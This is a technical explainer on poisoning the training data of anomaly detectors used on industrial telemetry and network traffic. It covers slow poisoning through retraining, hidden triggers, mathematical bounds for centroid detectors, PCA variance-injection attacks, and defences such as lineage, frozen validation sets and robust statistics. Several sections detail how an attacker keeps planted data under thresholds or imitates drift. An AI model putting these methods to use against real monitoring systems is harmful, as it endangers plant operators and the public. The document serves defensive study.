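# Poisoned training data in anomaly detectors, and how well data lineage and held-out validation catch it

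## How anomaly detectors learn from telemetry and how bad training data misleads them

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what a system's data look like in normal operation, scores new data by their distance from that pattern, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Factories, water utilities and network operators run these detectors on telemetry, the measurements and event records that a system continuously sends about its own state, such as tank levels, valve positions, traffic counts and log entries. Many detectors learn from normal data alone because normal behaviour is usually easier to collect than a comprehensive set of attacks (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*).

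Normal-only training is vulnerable because the training data define what counts as normal. If an intruder inserts records of an attack, the model fits them and later gives similar behaviour a low anomaly score. A broken export script can have the same effect. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Contamination is a broader term that covers any wrong or abnormal records in the training data, whatever their source.

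### From sensor to alarm

At a treatment plant, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the value to a programmable logic controller, a specialised computer that uses it to control the pumps and valves. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes how the controller then passes its readings to a separate part of the network, where operators watch them on a screen and a server called the historian stores them. The detector typically sits there too, so the values it receives have already passed through a sensor, a cable or radio link, and a controller.

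The stored reading later becomes training data. Engineers assemble a training set from sources that Ozbek and colleagues list as historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs and operators' notes. Much of this work is automated. A script selects the periods labelled "normal", matches up the columns of different files, drops rows it cannot read and rescales each sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1. For models that work on sequences, the data must also be cut into windows of, for instance, 30 consecutive readings. The tank level is now one number in one row of a very large table, and it counts as normal because somebody labelled the hour in which it was recorded as normal.

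The next step is to fit the model. In the detector that Kravchik and colleagues attack, a neural network learns to reproduce the values of all sensors at each moment. The residual is the difference between a sensor's observed value and the reproduced one. The detector takes the largest residual across the sensors at each moment and raises an alarm only if this maximum stays above the threshold throughout a short window. The window prevents brief spikes from setting off alarms, but an attack shorter than the window doesn't set one off either.

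A detector also needs a threshold for raising alarms. Ozbek and colleagues choose it using separate labelled data, which they assume to be clean, and then keep it fixed. Simpler detectors compute it from the training data, for example as the mean plus three standard deviations, so bad training data shift both the model and the threshold.

### The main families of detector

Detectors measure distance from normal in different ways. The simplest fit a mean and standard deviation to each sensor's readings. Distance methods compare a new reading with stored training readings; a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, may score it by its distance to the fifth-closest one. Density methods measure how closely other readings surround it, assuming that normal readings cluster and anomalous ones are isolated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which sensor readings usually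 vary together and scores a reading by how much of it those directions don't account for.

Two other families of detectors use prediction. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal data well and anything else badly, but Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* that standard autoencoders often rebuild anomalies well too. A forecasting model predicts the next values from recent ones, and its forecast error is the anomaly score.

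These designs represent normal behaviour differently, which affects how an attacker can corrupt that representation. If a detector uses a fifth-nearest-neighbour score, an attacker can bring the score of a planned attack near zero by getting five records close to it into the stored readings, however many legitimate records there are. A mean or a set of principal components is computed from all the records, so a handful of planted ones changes it little unless they are extreme.

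Most plants have dozens of sensors, and some faults appear only in the relation between them. A running pump and a flat tank level are each normal, but together they may mean a leak or a falsified reading. Zhong and colleagues note that inspecting one channel at a time often misses such cases, which is why newer detectors model the channels jointly. A range check on each column can miss poisoned training records for the same reason. The records can teach the detector a false relation between two sensors while every value stays within its usual range.

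### Drift and the retraining loop

Drift is a genuine change over time in the normal behaviour of the monitored system. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) sort it by shape in *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*. A degrading sensor produces steady drift, which they show in one channel of a water-treatment dataset. A reallocation of computing load produces a sudden step, and the seasons produce a cycle. A fixed alarm threshold handles all three poorly. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration on two datasets recorded at different times from the same testbed, where drift made a detector trained on the older data useless.

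Operators therefore retrain their detectors periodically. Kravchik and colleagues assume that new telemetry joins the training set only if it raised no alarm, and that the operator then refits the model on the enlarged set. This sensible precaution means that the current detector filters the training data for its successor, so an attacker can get false values into the training set by keeping them just under the alarm threshold. Doing this over many rounds of retraining is slow poisoning. Researchers have derived its limits mathematically and tested it on water-plant data. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) also identifies retraining for drift as the opening for attacks on industrial detectors.

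How much retraining a detector needs is less settled than the practice suggests. Parrino and colleagues compared 19 detectors fitted once on an initial stretch of data with 10 that update themselves as data arrive. Across 17 collections of real series, the fixed detectors scored 64% higher on average. The gap narrowed on series with marked drift, but fixed detectors still had most of the best scores. The self-updating detectors were lightweight algorithms, most of them built to spot isolated outliers, so the comparison does not show whether a plant can skip the scheduled refit of a large autoencoder. It does weaken the case for updating by default, because every update could also train the model on false data.

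### Where bad records get in

An attacker can falsify telemetry at the sensor. Kravchik and colleagues describe an intruder who replaces or reprograms a sensor, influences it from outside, or sends false values down its cable, without having to enter the protected network behind the controller. The controller and the detector then receive the same false value, and the historian stores it unchanged. Spare sensors help against breakdowns but much less against this attack, because they usually share the same location, protection and supplier.

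Later in the data pipeline, someone with access to the historian can alter stored values. This leaves the number of records unchanged, so counting them won't detect it. A preprocessing fault can cause the same damage by accident.

Missing labels can also mislead detectors that are trained only on normal data. Someone has to mark the bad periods so that a script can leave them out, and an unmarked attack goes into the training set as normal behaviour. Even in a widely used public collection of Yahoo test series, 122 of the 259 files contain anomalies in the segment meant for training, according to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026).

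A correct label can be applied to the wrong data when time zones don't match. Suppose an incident log records an attack from 14:00 to 14:30 local time, but the telemetry is timestamped in UTC, which is an hour off local time. A script that removes the logged period from the training data without converting the times will delete half an hour of good data and keep the attack. At one reading per second, 1,800 attack records per sensor stay in the training set.

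Units also change when a technician swaps a sensor or a software update converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Engineers merge exported files too, and Ozbek and colleagues note that doing this unsafely can put attack periods into an archive of normal operation. Data from an outside supplier add the supplier's mistakes to the operator's. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, warns that such data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice.

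### Accident and attack

An hour of telemetry mislabelled by accident and an hour planted by an attacker can put the same numbers in the training table, and so produce the same model. Unlike someone who mislabels data by accident, the attacker deliberately picks records that resemble a planned attack and avoids any that would stand out.

The kind of contamination seems to matter a good deal. *IMPACT* (2026), which proposes a way to find and relabel contaminated samples, moved some anomalies from the test data into the training data, at rates from 2% to 10%. Competing detectors got steadily worse because they learned to treat test anomalies similar to the planted ones as normal. *COMET* (2026), which presents a detector built on a learned codebook of normal patterns, used a synthetic mixture of four kinds of anomaly, with each event affecting a fifth of the variables. That detector held up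 on four of five datasets, even with up to 25% of the training time steps contaminated. The paper's explanation is that sparse and varied anomalies have little effect on the learned patterns.

The detectors and datasets differ, so this is only a hint, but it fits the mechanism. Scattered errors partly cancel out, while records that all err in the same direction do not. Some accidental errors are also consistent, such as a wrong time zone. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden anomalies and noise in training data as one of the two main obstacles to using these detectors in industry.

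### Missed attacks, false alarms and hidden triggers

An intruder usually wants the detector to miss something. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of security techniques, describes how the attacker plants training examples, the model learns the attacker's behaviour as normal, and the operator installs that model as a routine update.

Bad data can also make a detector too sensitive, so that it flags harmless behaviour. A stuck sensor is enough to cause this. Suppose a healthy sensor has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, with an alarm above the mean plus three standard deviations, at 106. If the sensor froze at exactly 100 for half of the training period, the computed standard deviation falls to 1.41 and the limit to 104.2. Assuming bell-shaped readings at one per second, false alarms rise from about 117 a day to about 1,460. Operators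 who face that many will probably loosen the limit or stop looking, and real attacks then go unnoticed.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern planted through the training data that makes a model misbehave only when the pattern appears. For an anomaly detector, the trigger could be a particular small wobble in one signal that makes the model score an attack as normal.

Unlike poisoning, evasion leaves training untouched. The model is sound, and the intruder shapes the live data to keep the anomaly score low. Kravchik and colleagues point out that this can be very hard for an attacker who controls only a few sensors and wants to do real physical damage, which gives such an attacker reason to turn to poisoning. An attacker using a hidden trigger needs access to the training data beforehand and to the live data later to activate the trigger.

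NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen cases. It says availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance scores, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. NIST classifies the poisoning of industrial detectors as availability poisoning, but the poisoning attack that Kravchik and colleagues define fits that category poorly, because it must let one specific attack go undetected while normal data still raise no alarms. NIST's claim about standard scores therefore probably doesn't apply to it.

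### One retraining step in numbers

The healthy sensor described above, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 2 and an alarm above 106, can illustrate a single round of poisoning. The sensor is invented, so the figures that follow are calculations, not measurements.

An attacker makes 5% of the readings in the next training set exactly 106. These readings don't exceed the limit, so they raise no alarm and all enter the training set. The new mean is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 106 = 100.3. The new variance has two parts: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 from the ordinary scatter, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71 from the distance between the two groups. The total is 5.51, so the standard deviation is about 2.35. The new limit is 100.3 + 3 × 2.35, or about 107.3.

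Only 0.3 of that rise comes from the mean. The rest, about 1.0, comes from the wider spread, which is multiplied by three. *AdaTrendLike* (2026), which tests a trend-based detector on contaminated data, reports the same effect in a real model, where abnormal records inflate the estimated variance and make anomalies harder to detect.

If a fault raises the sensor's average to 107, with the usual scatter, the old detector misses about 31% of those readings and the new one misses about 57%. But on healthy data, the false-alarm rate drops from 0.135% to about 0.012%. An operator who watches only the number of false alarms will think the retraining went well.

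A unit error does far more damage in one step. If the readings are in Celsius and 5% of the training records arrive in Fahrenheit, those records centre on 212, and the limit jumps to about 179. The live detector won't catch the error if the export script does the conversion, because the readings have already passed the detector by then. But anyone who plots the training data will see the second cluster at once, whereas readings at 106 look like the upper edge of normal.

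### Scoring a detector, and two defences

The miss rate is the share of real attacks or faults that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal data that raises one. Researchers often combine both kinds of error into a score from 0 to 1, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of attacks found. One detector that Ozbek and colleagues dropped from their comparison found 92% of the attacks, but only 11% of its alarms were real, so its F1 was 0.20.

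Point adjustment, a scoring convention, can inflate published F1 figures. It counts the whole of a long attack as detected if a single correct alarm falls anywhere inside it. Zhong and colleagues warn that even random anomaly scores can look competitive under this convention, and they advise against using it.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one; guessing gives 0.5. Parrino and colleagues note that AUC makes detectors look better than they are when bad items are rare, and they prefer a variant based on precision and recall. With 100 bad readings in a million, for example, a detector that ranks each bad reading above 99% of the good ones has an AUC of 0.99. About 10,000 good readings still rank above the bad ones, so an alarm threshold low enough to catch the bad readings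 produces roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one. AUC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. The poisoned sensor detector above ranks readings by height as it did before, so its AUC is unchanged, although it now misses more than half of the faulty readings.

Lineage, or provenance, is a record of each data item's source, time and processing steps. For one tank reading, it would list the sensor, the time of measurement, the unit, the export from the historian and every script that changed the reading. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits, and adding cryptographic hashes. These are short codes, computed from a file, that reveal any later change to it.

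A frozen validation set is test data fixed at a known time, protected from change and never used for training. An operator can use it in a release check, which allows a retrained detector into service only if it passes stated tests. Engineers can use lineage to trace where a training record came from and what was done to it, and the frozen validation set to test how a detector trained on those records behaves.

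Held-out validation can measure missed faults only if the set includes labelled faults. For the invented sensor, the poisoned detector would look better on a set of only healthy readings, because false alarms fell about elevenfold. Adding labelled faults around 107 would reveal that the miss rate rose from 31% to 57%.

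## Mathematical results on how far bad data can move a detector

One round of poisoning raised the invented sensor's alarm limit from 106 to about 107.3. If an attacker repeats the step after every refit, the total shift depends on how much old data the detector keeps, how much genuine data arrives alongside the false records, and whether the alarm threshold is computed from the training data. Exact formulas exist for a few simple detectors.

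The best-studied case is the centroid detector. It stores the mean of its training points, called the centre, and raises an alarm for any new point farther from the centre than a fixed radius. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit Nelson (2005) and Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the first analysis of such a detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the new data.

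### The best attack on a centroid detector

The detector in this analysis updates itself after every new point. If the point lies within the radius around the centre, it joins the training data and the centre moves slightly towards it. If not, the detector raises an alarm and discards the point. The starting data are clean. The attacker can add points but can't change stored ones, and knows the algorithm, the data and the current position of the centre. Kloft and Laskov justify assuming that the attacker knows the centre by arguing that anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same centre.

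The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular target outside the radius. The best point to plant is where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary. The detector would discard anything farther out, and any other accepted point would move the centre less toward the target. The boundary moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point a little closer to the target.

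The radius is the natural unit for measuring how far the centre has moved. A target four radii from the original centre becomes acceptable once the centre has moved three radii towards it.

### How the detector's memory changes the attacker's effort

Suppose the detector starts with n points and never discards any. The first planted point makes up 1/(n+1) of the data and so moves the centre by that fraction of a radius, the second by 1/(n+2), and so on. After i planted points, the total shift D, in radii, is the sum of these fractions, which is at most ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, and Nelson and Joseph's result is that this number grows exponentially with the distance. With 1,000 starting points and a shift of three radii, the formula gives 19,086 planted points, and adding up the fractions exactly gives about ten more.

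A detector that keeps all its past data also adapts more and more slowly to drift, although drift is the reason for retraining it. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that hold a fixed number of points, n. In the simplest version, every new point enters the mean with weight 1/n, however long the detector has been running. Each planted point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so i planted points move it by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, moving it three radii takes 3,000 points.

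Many operators would instead keep a sliding window, in which each new point replaces the oldest. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar to the simple one. A step-by-step calculation gives a somewhat faster attack, because the oldest points lie behind the moving centre and removing them also pushes it forward. By this calculation, an attacker needs about 1,670 points to move the centre three radii.

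| What the detector remembers (n = 1,000) | Planted points for a shift of 3 radii | Planted points for a shift of 0.179 radii |
|---|---|---|
| All history | about 19,100 | 196 |
| Each new point enters with weight 1/n | 3,000 | 179 |
| The latest 1,000 points | about 1,670 | 165 |

The last column uses the distance to the farthest attack in Kloft and Laskov's tests on web traffic. At that distance a full memory hardly helps, because e^D − 1 is close to D when D is small. The exponential protection only matters for targets far outside normal behaviour, and an attacker who can choose the target will pick a nearer one.

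Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that deletes the stored point most similar to each new arrival, which is intended to make near-identical planted points replace one another. They started with 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. The attacker's progress was still linear, and it got faster as the number of dimensions rose. In high dimensions, this rule was even less secure than the simple one.

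Refitting on a schedule slows the attacker if the detector keeps all its history. The boundary doesn't move between refits, so the points planted for the next refit all sit at the same distance, and however many there are, they move the centre by less than one radius. Kloft and Laskov note Nelson and Joseph's finding that a cap on the number of updates leaves the growth exponential. To shift the centre by D radii in T refits, the attacker's best plan is to multiply the stored data by the same factor each time, which takes n((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1) planted points. The three-radius shift takes about 34,400 points with ten refits and 255,000 with four, and is impossible with three. But if each refit uses only the newest data and the attacker supplies all of it, every refit moves the centre by a full radius.

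### When genuine data pull the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Kloft and Laskov next assume that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise genuine, and that it enters with weight 1/n. A planted point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. Once the centre has shifted by D radii, a genuine point pulls it back by D/n of a radius on average, because genuine points still scatter around the original centre. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii.

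An attacker with 5% of the points can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and one with 20% by at most 0.25, however long the attack lasts. By the same formula, a shift of three radii takes 75% of the points. (The paper's sentence on when an attack fails has its inequality reversed, but the formula and the tests agree.)

The 75% figure is too optimistic because its derivation assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point, however far the centre has moved. Genuine points lie within one radius of the original centre, so after a shift of more than two radii, all of them fall outside the boundary. A detector that discards points it classifies as abnormal would then learn only from the attacker's data.

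Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a limit on false alarms. In this second version, the detector accepts genuine points only within the radius, and it returns to its original clean centre if the share of genuine points it rejects rises above α. The expected shift is then at most (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, against 0.053 without rejections. The limit therefore keeps the earlier bound nearly true, without tightening it, once the detector starts to reject genuine data.

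This version also assumes that genuine data are symmetric about the original centre along the direction of the attack. It requires knowing the false-alarm rate, too. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate this rate.

### The tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and randomly selected 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data. They used 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences, as attacks. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains.

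In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector had 250 training points and, each time a new point arrived, deleted the existing point nearest to it. The attacker got an exploit accepted by planting points equal to between 2% and 35% of the training set, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The attack progressed linearly, at about half the speed given by the formula for the simple rule. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations needed to build a real request near the ideal point.

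The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary of a detector with 1,000 training points and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For an attacker who controls a limited share of traffic, the formula gives required shares of 5.5% to 15.2% at these distances. In simulations, the most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of traffic and failed at 14%. The nearest, with a predicted threshold of 5.5%, succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

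The agreement is close, but the simulation drew its normal requests at random from a fixed pool, so the assumption of a fixed distribution was guaranteed to hold. The tests confirm the formula for a detector operating in that setting. Telemetry violates these conditions in at least three ways. The figures below are calculated from Kloft and Laskov's model and are not results from their paper.

The model assumes that the attacker's points are spread evenly through the stream. An attacker limited to 5% of 10,000 points could instead send all 500 in a row, perhaps at night, and move a detector with n = 1,000 by half a radius, nearly ten times the bound. The cap on the attacker's share therefore has to hold over the span of data the detector retains, not just on average over the long run. A limit on false alarms might catch the burst, but only if genuine data reveal the damage before the attack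 arrives.

Drift also affects the limit on the expected shift. If the true centre of normal behaviour moves towards the target, the limit moves by the same distance. The most distant exploit is 0.179 radii from acceptance. If ordinary drift covers 0.15 radii of that distance, the attacker needs about 2.8% of the traffic instead of 15.2%. Correlation between neighbouring readings matters less here because the limit on the expected shift uses only their average, but it would affect how widely actual shifts scatter around that expectation.

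The most serious mismatch is in what counts as the attacker's "share" of the data. An intruder who replaces one of a plant's 50 sensors supplies only a fiftieth of the numbers but contributes to every record. No genuine readings from that sensor remain to pull its average back, so the attacker has full control in that direction and progress is linear. Ordinary variation in the other 49 sensors slows it somewhat by using up part of the radius. The false-alarm rate needn't rise either, since the intruder keeps each false value within the boundary. The reassuring bounds therefore suit web servers with many independent visitors much better than a plant with a tampered sensor.

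### When the training data also set the threshold

Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed and remark that learning it would expose the radius itself to poisoning. The invented sensor, whose alarm limit is the mean plus k standard deviations with k = 3, shows how much difference a learned radius makes.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the clean readings and d the distance from their mean to the current limit. The attacker puts a share p of the next training set exactly at the limit. The new mean is then pd above the clean mean, and the new variance is (1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)d². The next limit therefore lies at a distance of

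pd + k√((1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)d²).

The process settles when this equals d. Solving for d gives

d = kσ / √(1 − (1 + k²)p).

With σ = 2, k = 3 and p = 5%, the square root is √0.5 and d is 8.49. The limit rises from 106 to 107.3, 107.9 and 108.2 in the first three rounds and settles at about 108.5. If a fault then raises the average reading to 107, the detector misses about 77% of readings, up from 31% before the attack and 57% after the first round.

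The formula fails when (1 + k²)p reaches 1, or p = 10% for k = 3. At exactly 10%, the limit rises without bound, but by a smaller step at each refit. At 15%, its distance from the clean mean eventually grows by about 22% per refit, until the limit reaches the top of the sensor's range.

| Share of false readings in every training set | Final limit if the margin stays fixed at 6 | Final limit if each refit recomputes the margin |
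|---|---|---|
| 1% | 106.1 | 106.3 |
| 5% | 106.3 | 108.5 |
| 8% | 106.5 | 113.4 |
| 9% | 106.6 | 119.0 |
| 10% | 106.7 | no limit |

The middle column is Kloft and Laskov's bound, 106 + 6p/(1 − p), applied to a single sensor. Choosing the threshold on separate clean data and keeping it fixed, as Ozbek and colleagues do, is therefore a defence against this attack. Raising k reduces false alarms but also lowers the critical share, 1/(1 + k²), from 10% at k = 3 to 5.9% at k = 4.

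These results are calculated for an invented sensor. They assume that the clean readings keep the same mean and spread, that every training set is new and large enough for sampling noise to be negligible, that the attacker controls the same share of the readings each time and knows the current limit, and that nobody runs any other check. The last assumption matters most. At a limit of 108.5, one reading in twenty would be at a value that clean readings exceed about once in 90,000, and anyone who compared the new training data with the original would notice the excess.

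### What a test on the values can prove

A careful attacker would try to avoid such a spike. False readings are hardest for the operator to catch when they look like genuine drift, such as the slow rise of an ageing sensor. A standard bound from hypothesis testing limits how well any check on the values can distinguish the two.

Take two ways in which a new training set could arise. In one, the monitored system has really changed. In the other, an attacker has written the change into the data. A test looks at the values and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under genuine drift, and its miss rate is the probability of no alarm under poisoning. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes assign to any one event. "The test raises an alarm" is one such event, so its probability under poisoning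 can exceed its probability under drift by at most that distance. It follows that

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.1, a test that raises false alarms on 5% of genuinely drifted datasets must miss at least 85% of the poisoned ones. At a distance of zero, no test can do better than random guessing, however much computing power it uses.

The distance is between whole training sets, so small differences in each reading can add up over many readings and may help the operator detect the poison. Suppose genuine drift would leave the sensor's mean at 100 and the poison raises it to 100.3, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The distance is only 0.06 for a single reading, but about 0.55 for 100 independent readings. To use this difference, the operator has to know what genuine drift would have looked like. If a rise to 100.3 is itself plausible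 for an ageing sensor, the attacker can imitate that drift, and more data of the same kind won't help.

If real drift and poisoning produce identical training data, they also produce identical detectors. The new detector is correct if the drift is real, because the tank or pump now behaves differently, and wrong if the data were poisoned. The two cases differ in how the physical system behaves, which the training values alone don't reveal. Scores on a frozen validation set can't reveal the cause either, since they depend only on the retrained detector and the test data, which are the same in both cases. The scores can still show that the detector no longer finds a known fault, which may be reason enough not to deploy it.

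The bound for values alone doesn't apply to a test that also uses records of their origin. The relevant distance then includes those records, and adding a column can never make it smaller. If someone edits readings in the historian and the edited file no longer matches its stored hash, while unedited files always do, the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error-free test. Trusted timestamps can help in a similar way. But if the intruder tampers with the sensor itself, the false readings arrive with the right source, time and hash. The extra column is then the same with or without tampering, so it doesn't increase the distance. A second measurement of the same tank, by an instrument the intruder doesn't control, could still distinguish the two cases.

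### A claim of provable detection

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that if an attack effectively poisons a dataset, a test can detect it. They study classification, where each example has one of a finite set of labels, and mainly consider attacks that use hidden triggers.

Their test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. It pairs a new input with each possible label and, for each dataset, computes a p-value, the share of examples at least as unusual as that pair. For each dataset, the labels with p-values above a chosen level ε form a prediction set of plausible labels. If the two sets have no label in common, the test flags the input as poisoned.

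If both datasets are clean, each prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, so the two sets should rarely be disjoint. The paper puts the chance that they are disjoint at no more than 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. An attack counts as effective at level r if the attacker's label is implausible given the clean data and is the only plausible label given the poisoned data, so at that level the two sets are disjoint by definition.

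Much of the result therefore depends on how the paper defines an effective attack, and the theorem doesn't cover attacks that do damage without meeting that definition. The 9.75% also limits false alarms on clean data, although Esfandiari and colleagues describe their guarantee as a bound on missed detections. The proof multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent, even though both involve the same test example. This mistake makes little practical difference, because adding the two error probabilities gives a bound of 2ε, or 10%, without assuming independence.

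The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. With a small patch on 1% of the training images and ε at 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the patched photographs and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. For the traffic signs, the figures were 1.7% and zero. Attacks that poisoned fewer images were harder to catch. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the patch still worked on 88% of traffic signs, and the test missed 27.5% of the patched ones. The experiments also included Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

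None of this contradicts the bound on total variation distance. The test has a clean reference set and treats any departure from it as suspicious, including genuine drift. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data could have the same distribution as clean data.

The theorem also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every reordering of the dataset is equally probable. A shuffled pile of photographs meets this requirement, but a series of tank-level readings doesn't, because each reading is close to the one before it and shuffling would destroy that pattern. The paper excludes time-series data and regression (the prediction of numerical values). A detector trained only on normal data poses a further problem because it has no competing labels on which the two prediction sets could differ.

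An engineer could cut telemetry into long windows, label some as faults and space the windows far enough apart to be nearly independent. That might make the exchangeability assumption tolerable for a plant whose normal behaviour never changes. But operators retrain when normal behaviour drifts, and drift makes later windows differ systematically from earlier ones, so exchangeability fails again and the guarantee no longer holds.

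## Experiments with slow poisoning of detectors that keep retraining

The centroid formulas describe a detector with one mean and one boundary. Detectors for networks and industrial plants model many signals together, and most of what researchers know about poisoning them comes from experiments. In 2008 and 2009, a group at Berkeley and Intel poisoned a detector of attacks on a backbone network. From 2020 to 2022, researchers at Ben-Gurion University, later joined by others at the University of Cagliari, poisoned detectors for water plants and a simulated chemical plant.

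### How extra traffic turns a principal component

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes poisoning a detector of denial-of-service attacks on Abilene, a backbone network for American universities with 12 sites where traffic entered and left. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic, which raises the volume on every link along its route. The detector looks for these floods using only the volume on each link, without measuring the individual flows between pairs of sites.

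The detector received the traffic volumes on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Because a flow can cross several links, the volumes rise and fall together, and four principal components capture most of the normal variation. The detector scores each new measurement by its residual, the part these components do not capture. It computes its alarm limit, called the Q-statistic, from the residuals in the training data.

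PCA finds the directions with the most variance, whatever causes the variance. An attacker who controls one entry site can send irregular bursts of useless traffic along the route of a planned flood. The bursts add variance in that direction, so the components point closer to that direction after the next refit. The detector then treats much of the flood as normal variation.

Suppose normal traffic has a variance of 100 in one direction and 4 at right angles to it, and the detector keeps a single principal component. A flood at 60° to the main direction leaves 87% of its size in the remainder. If the attacker adds traffic with a variance of 100 along the direction of the flood, the component turns by 31° and only 48% is left. The added traffic also raises the standard deviation of the remainders in the training data from 2 to about 7.3, so an alarm limit set at three standard deviations rises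 3.6-fold. Together, these changes mean the flood must be 6.5 times as large to raise an alarm. The higher limit contributes more to that increase than the turned component does.

### One week of poisoning and several

In the one-week attack, Rubinstein and colleagues added traffic throughout one week, trained the detector on that week's traffic and launched the flood the next week. A detector trained on clean traffic missed 4% of floods. The miss rate doubled when the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route, and reached 24% when the attacker added 10%.

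These figures are for an attacker who watches the entry site and adds more traffic when it is already busy. An attacker who sent bursts at random times did less damage. Keeping more principal components, an obvious response for an operator, didn't protect the detector.

The slow version spreads the poisoning over several weekly refits. When traffic rose 5% from week to week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. If the increases compound, traffic ends about 16% above its starting level. The slow attack therefore uses a larger total volume than the one-week attack, which partly explains its higher miss rate.

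In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the miss rate rose substantially within a few weeks. The two slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were stealthier. Nelson also tracked how much of the added traffic the detector rejected each week.

The 4% miss rate is an average, and attacks on some routes needed little poisoning. Nelson measured how strongly extra traffic on each of the 144 flows between sites showed up in the remainder. On the flows connecting Chicago and Los Angeles, it showed up only weakly in all 24 weeks of data, so even an unpoisoned detector had a good chance of missing a flood there.

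### The ANTIDOTE defence

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied three poisoning schemes and developed a detector that resists them. The detector, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with PCA-Grid, which looks for the directions in which typical measurements vary most, using a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. It also replaces the Q-statistic with a limit from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

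The new limit is necessary because PCA-Grid leaves larger residuals for some normal traffic. Nelson found that the Q-statistic would flag too much of this traffic, while the Laplace limit gave a reasonable result. With ordinary PCA, the two limits were almost the same.

For the invented sensor from the earlier sections, planting 5% of readings at the alarm limit in every training set eventually raised that limit from 106 to about 108.5. If the detector instead uses the median in place of the mean, and estimates the spread from the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the readings from their median), the limit rises only to about 106.5 and stays there. These robust measures depend on how many readings lie far out, but not on how far out. At 10% planted readings, the ordinary limit grows without end, while the robust one settles at about 107.1.

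On clean Abilene traffic, ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed similarly. One week of poisoning with 10% extra traffic made the original detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms much worse, but ANTIDOTE's only slightly worse. Nelson's measurements of individual flows were consistent with this. With PCA-Grid, extra traffic showed up clearly in the remainder on almost every flow, including those between Chicago and Los Angeles.

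Robust statistics work only when most of the data is good. The attacker on Abilene adds bursts to otherwise genuine traffic, so the median still describes genuine traffic. An intruder who replaces every reading from a sensor moves that sensor's median as easily as its mean, so a robust estimate for that sensor alone offers no protection.

### A detector trained across many computers

Computers in an organisation can also train a detector together. *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, from the security company F-Secure's work with the EU research project SHERPA, examines a detector of unusual process launches, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Each computer builds a local model of which programs start which others, and the system merges these into a global model, so one compromised computer can affect the detector that protects all of them.

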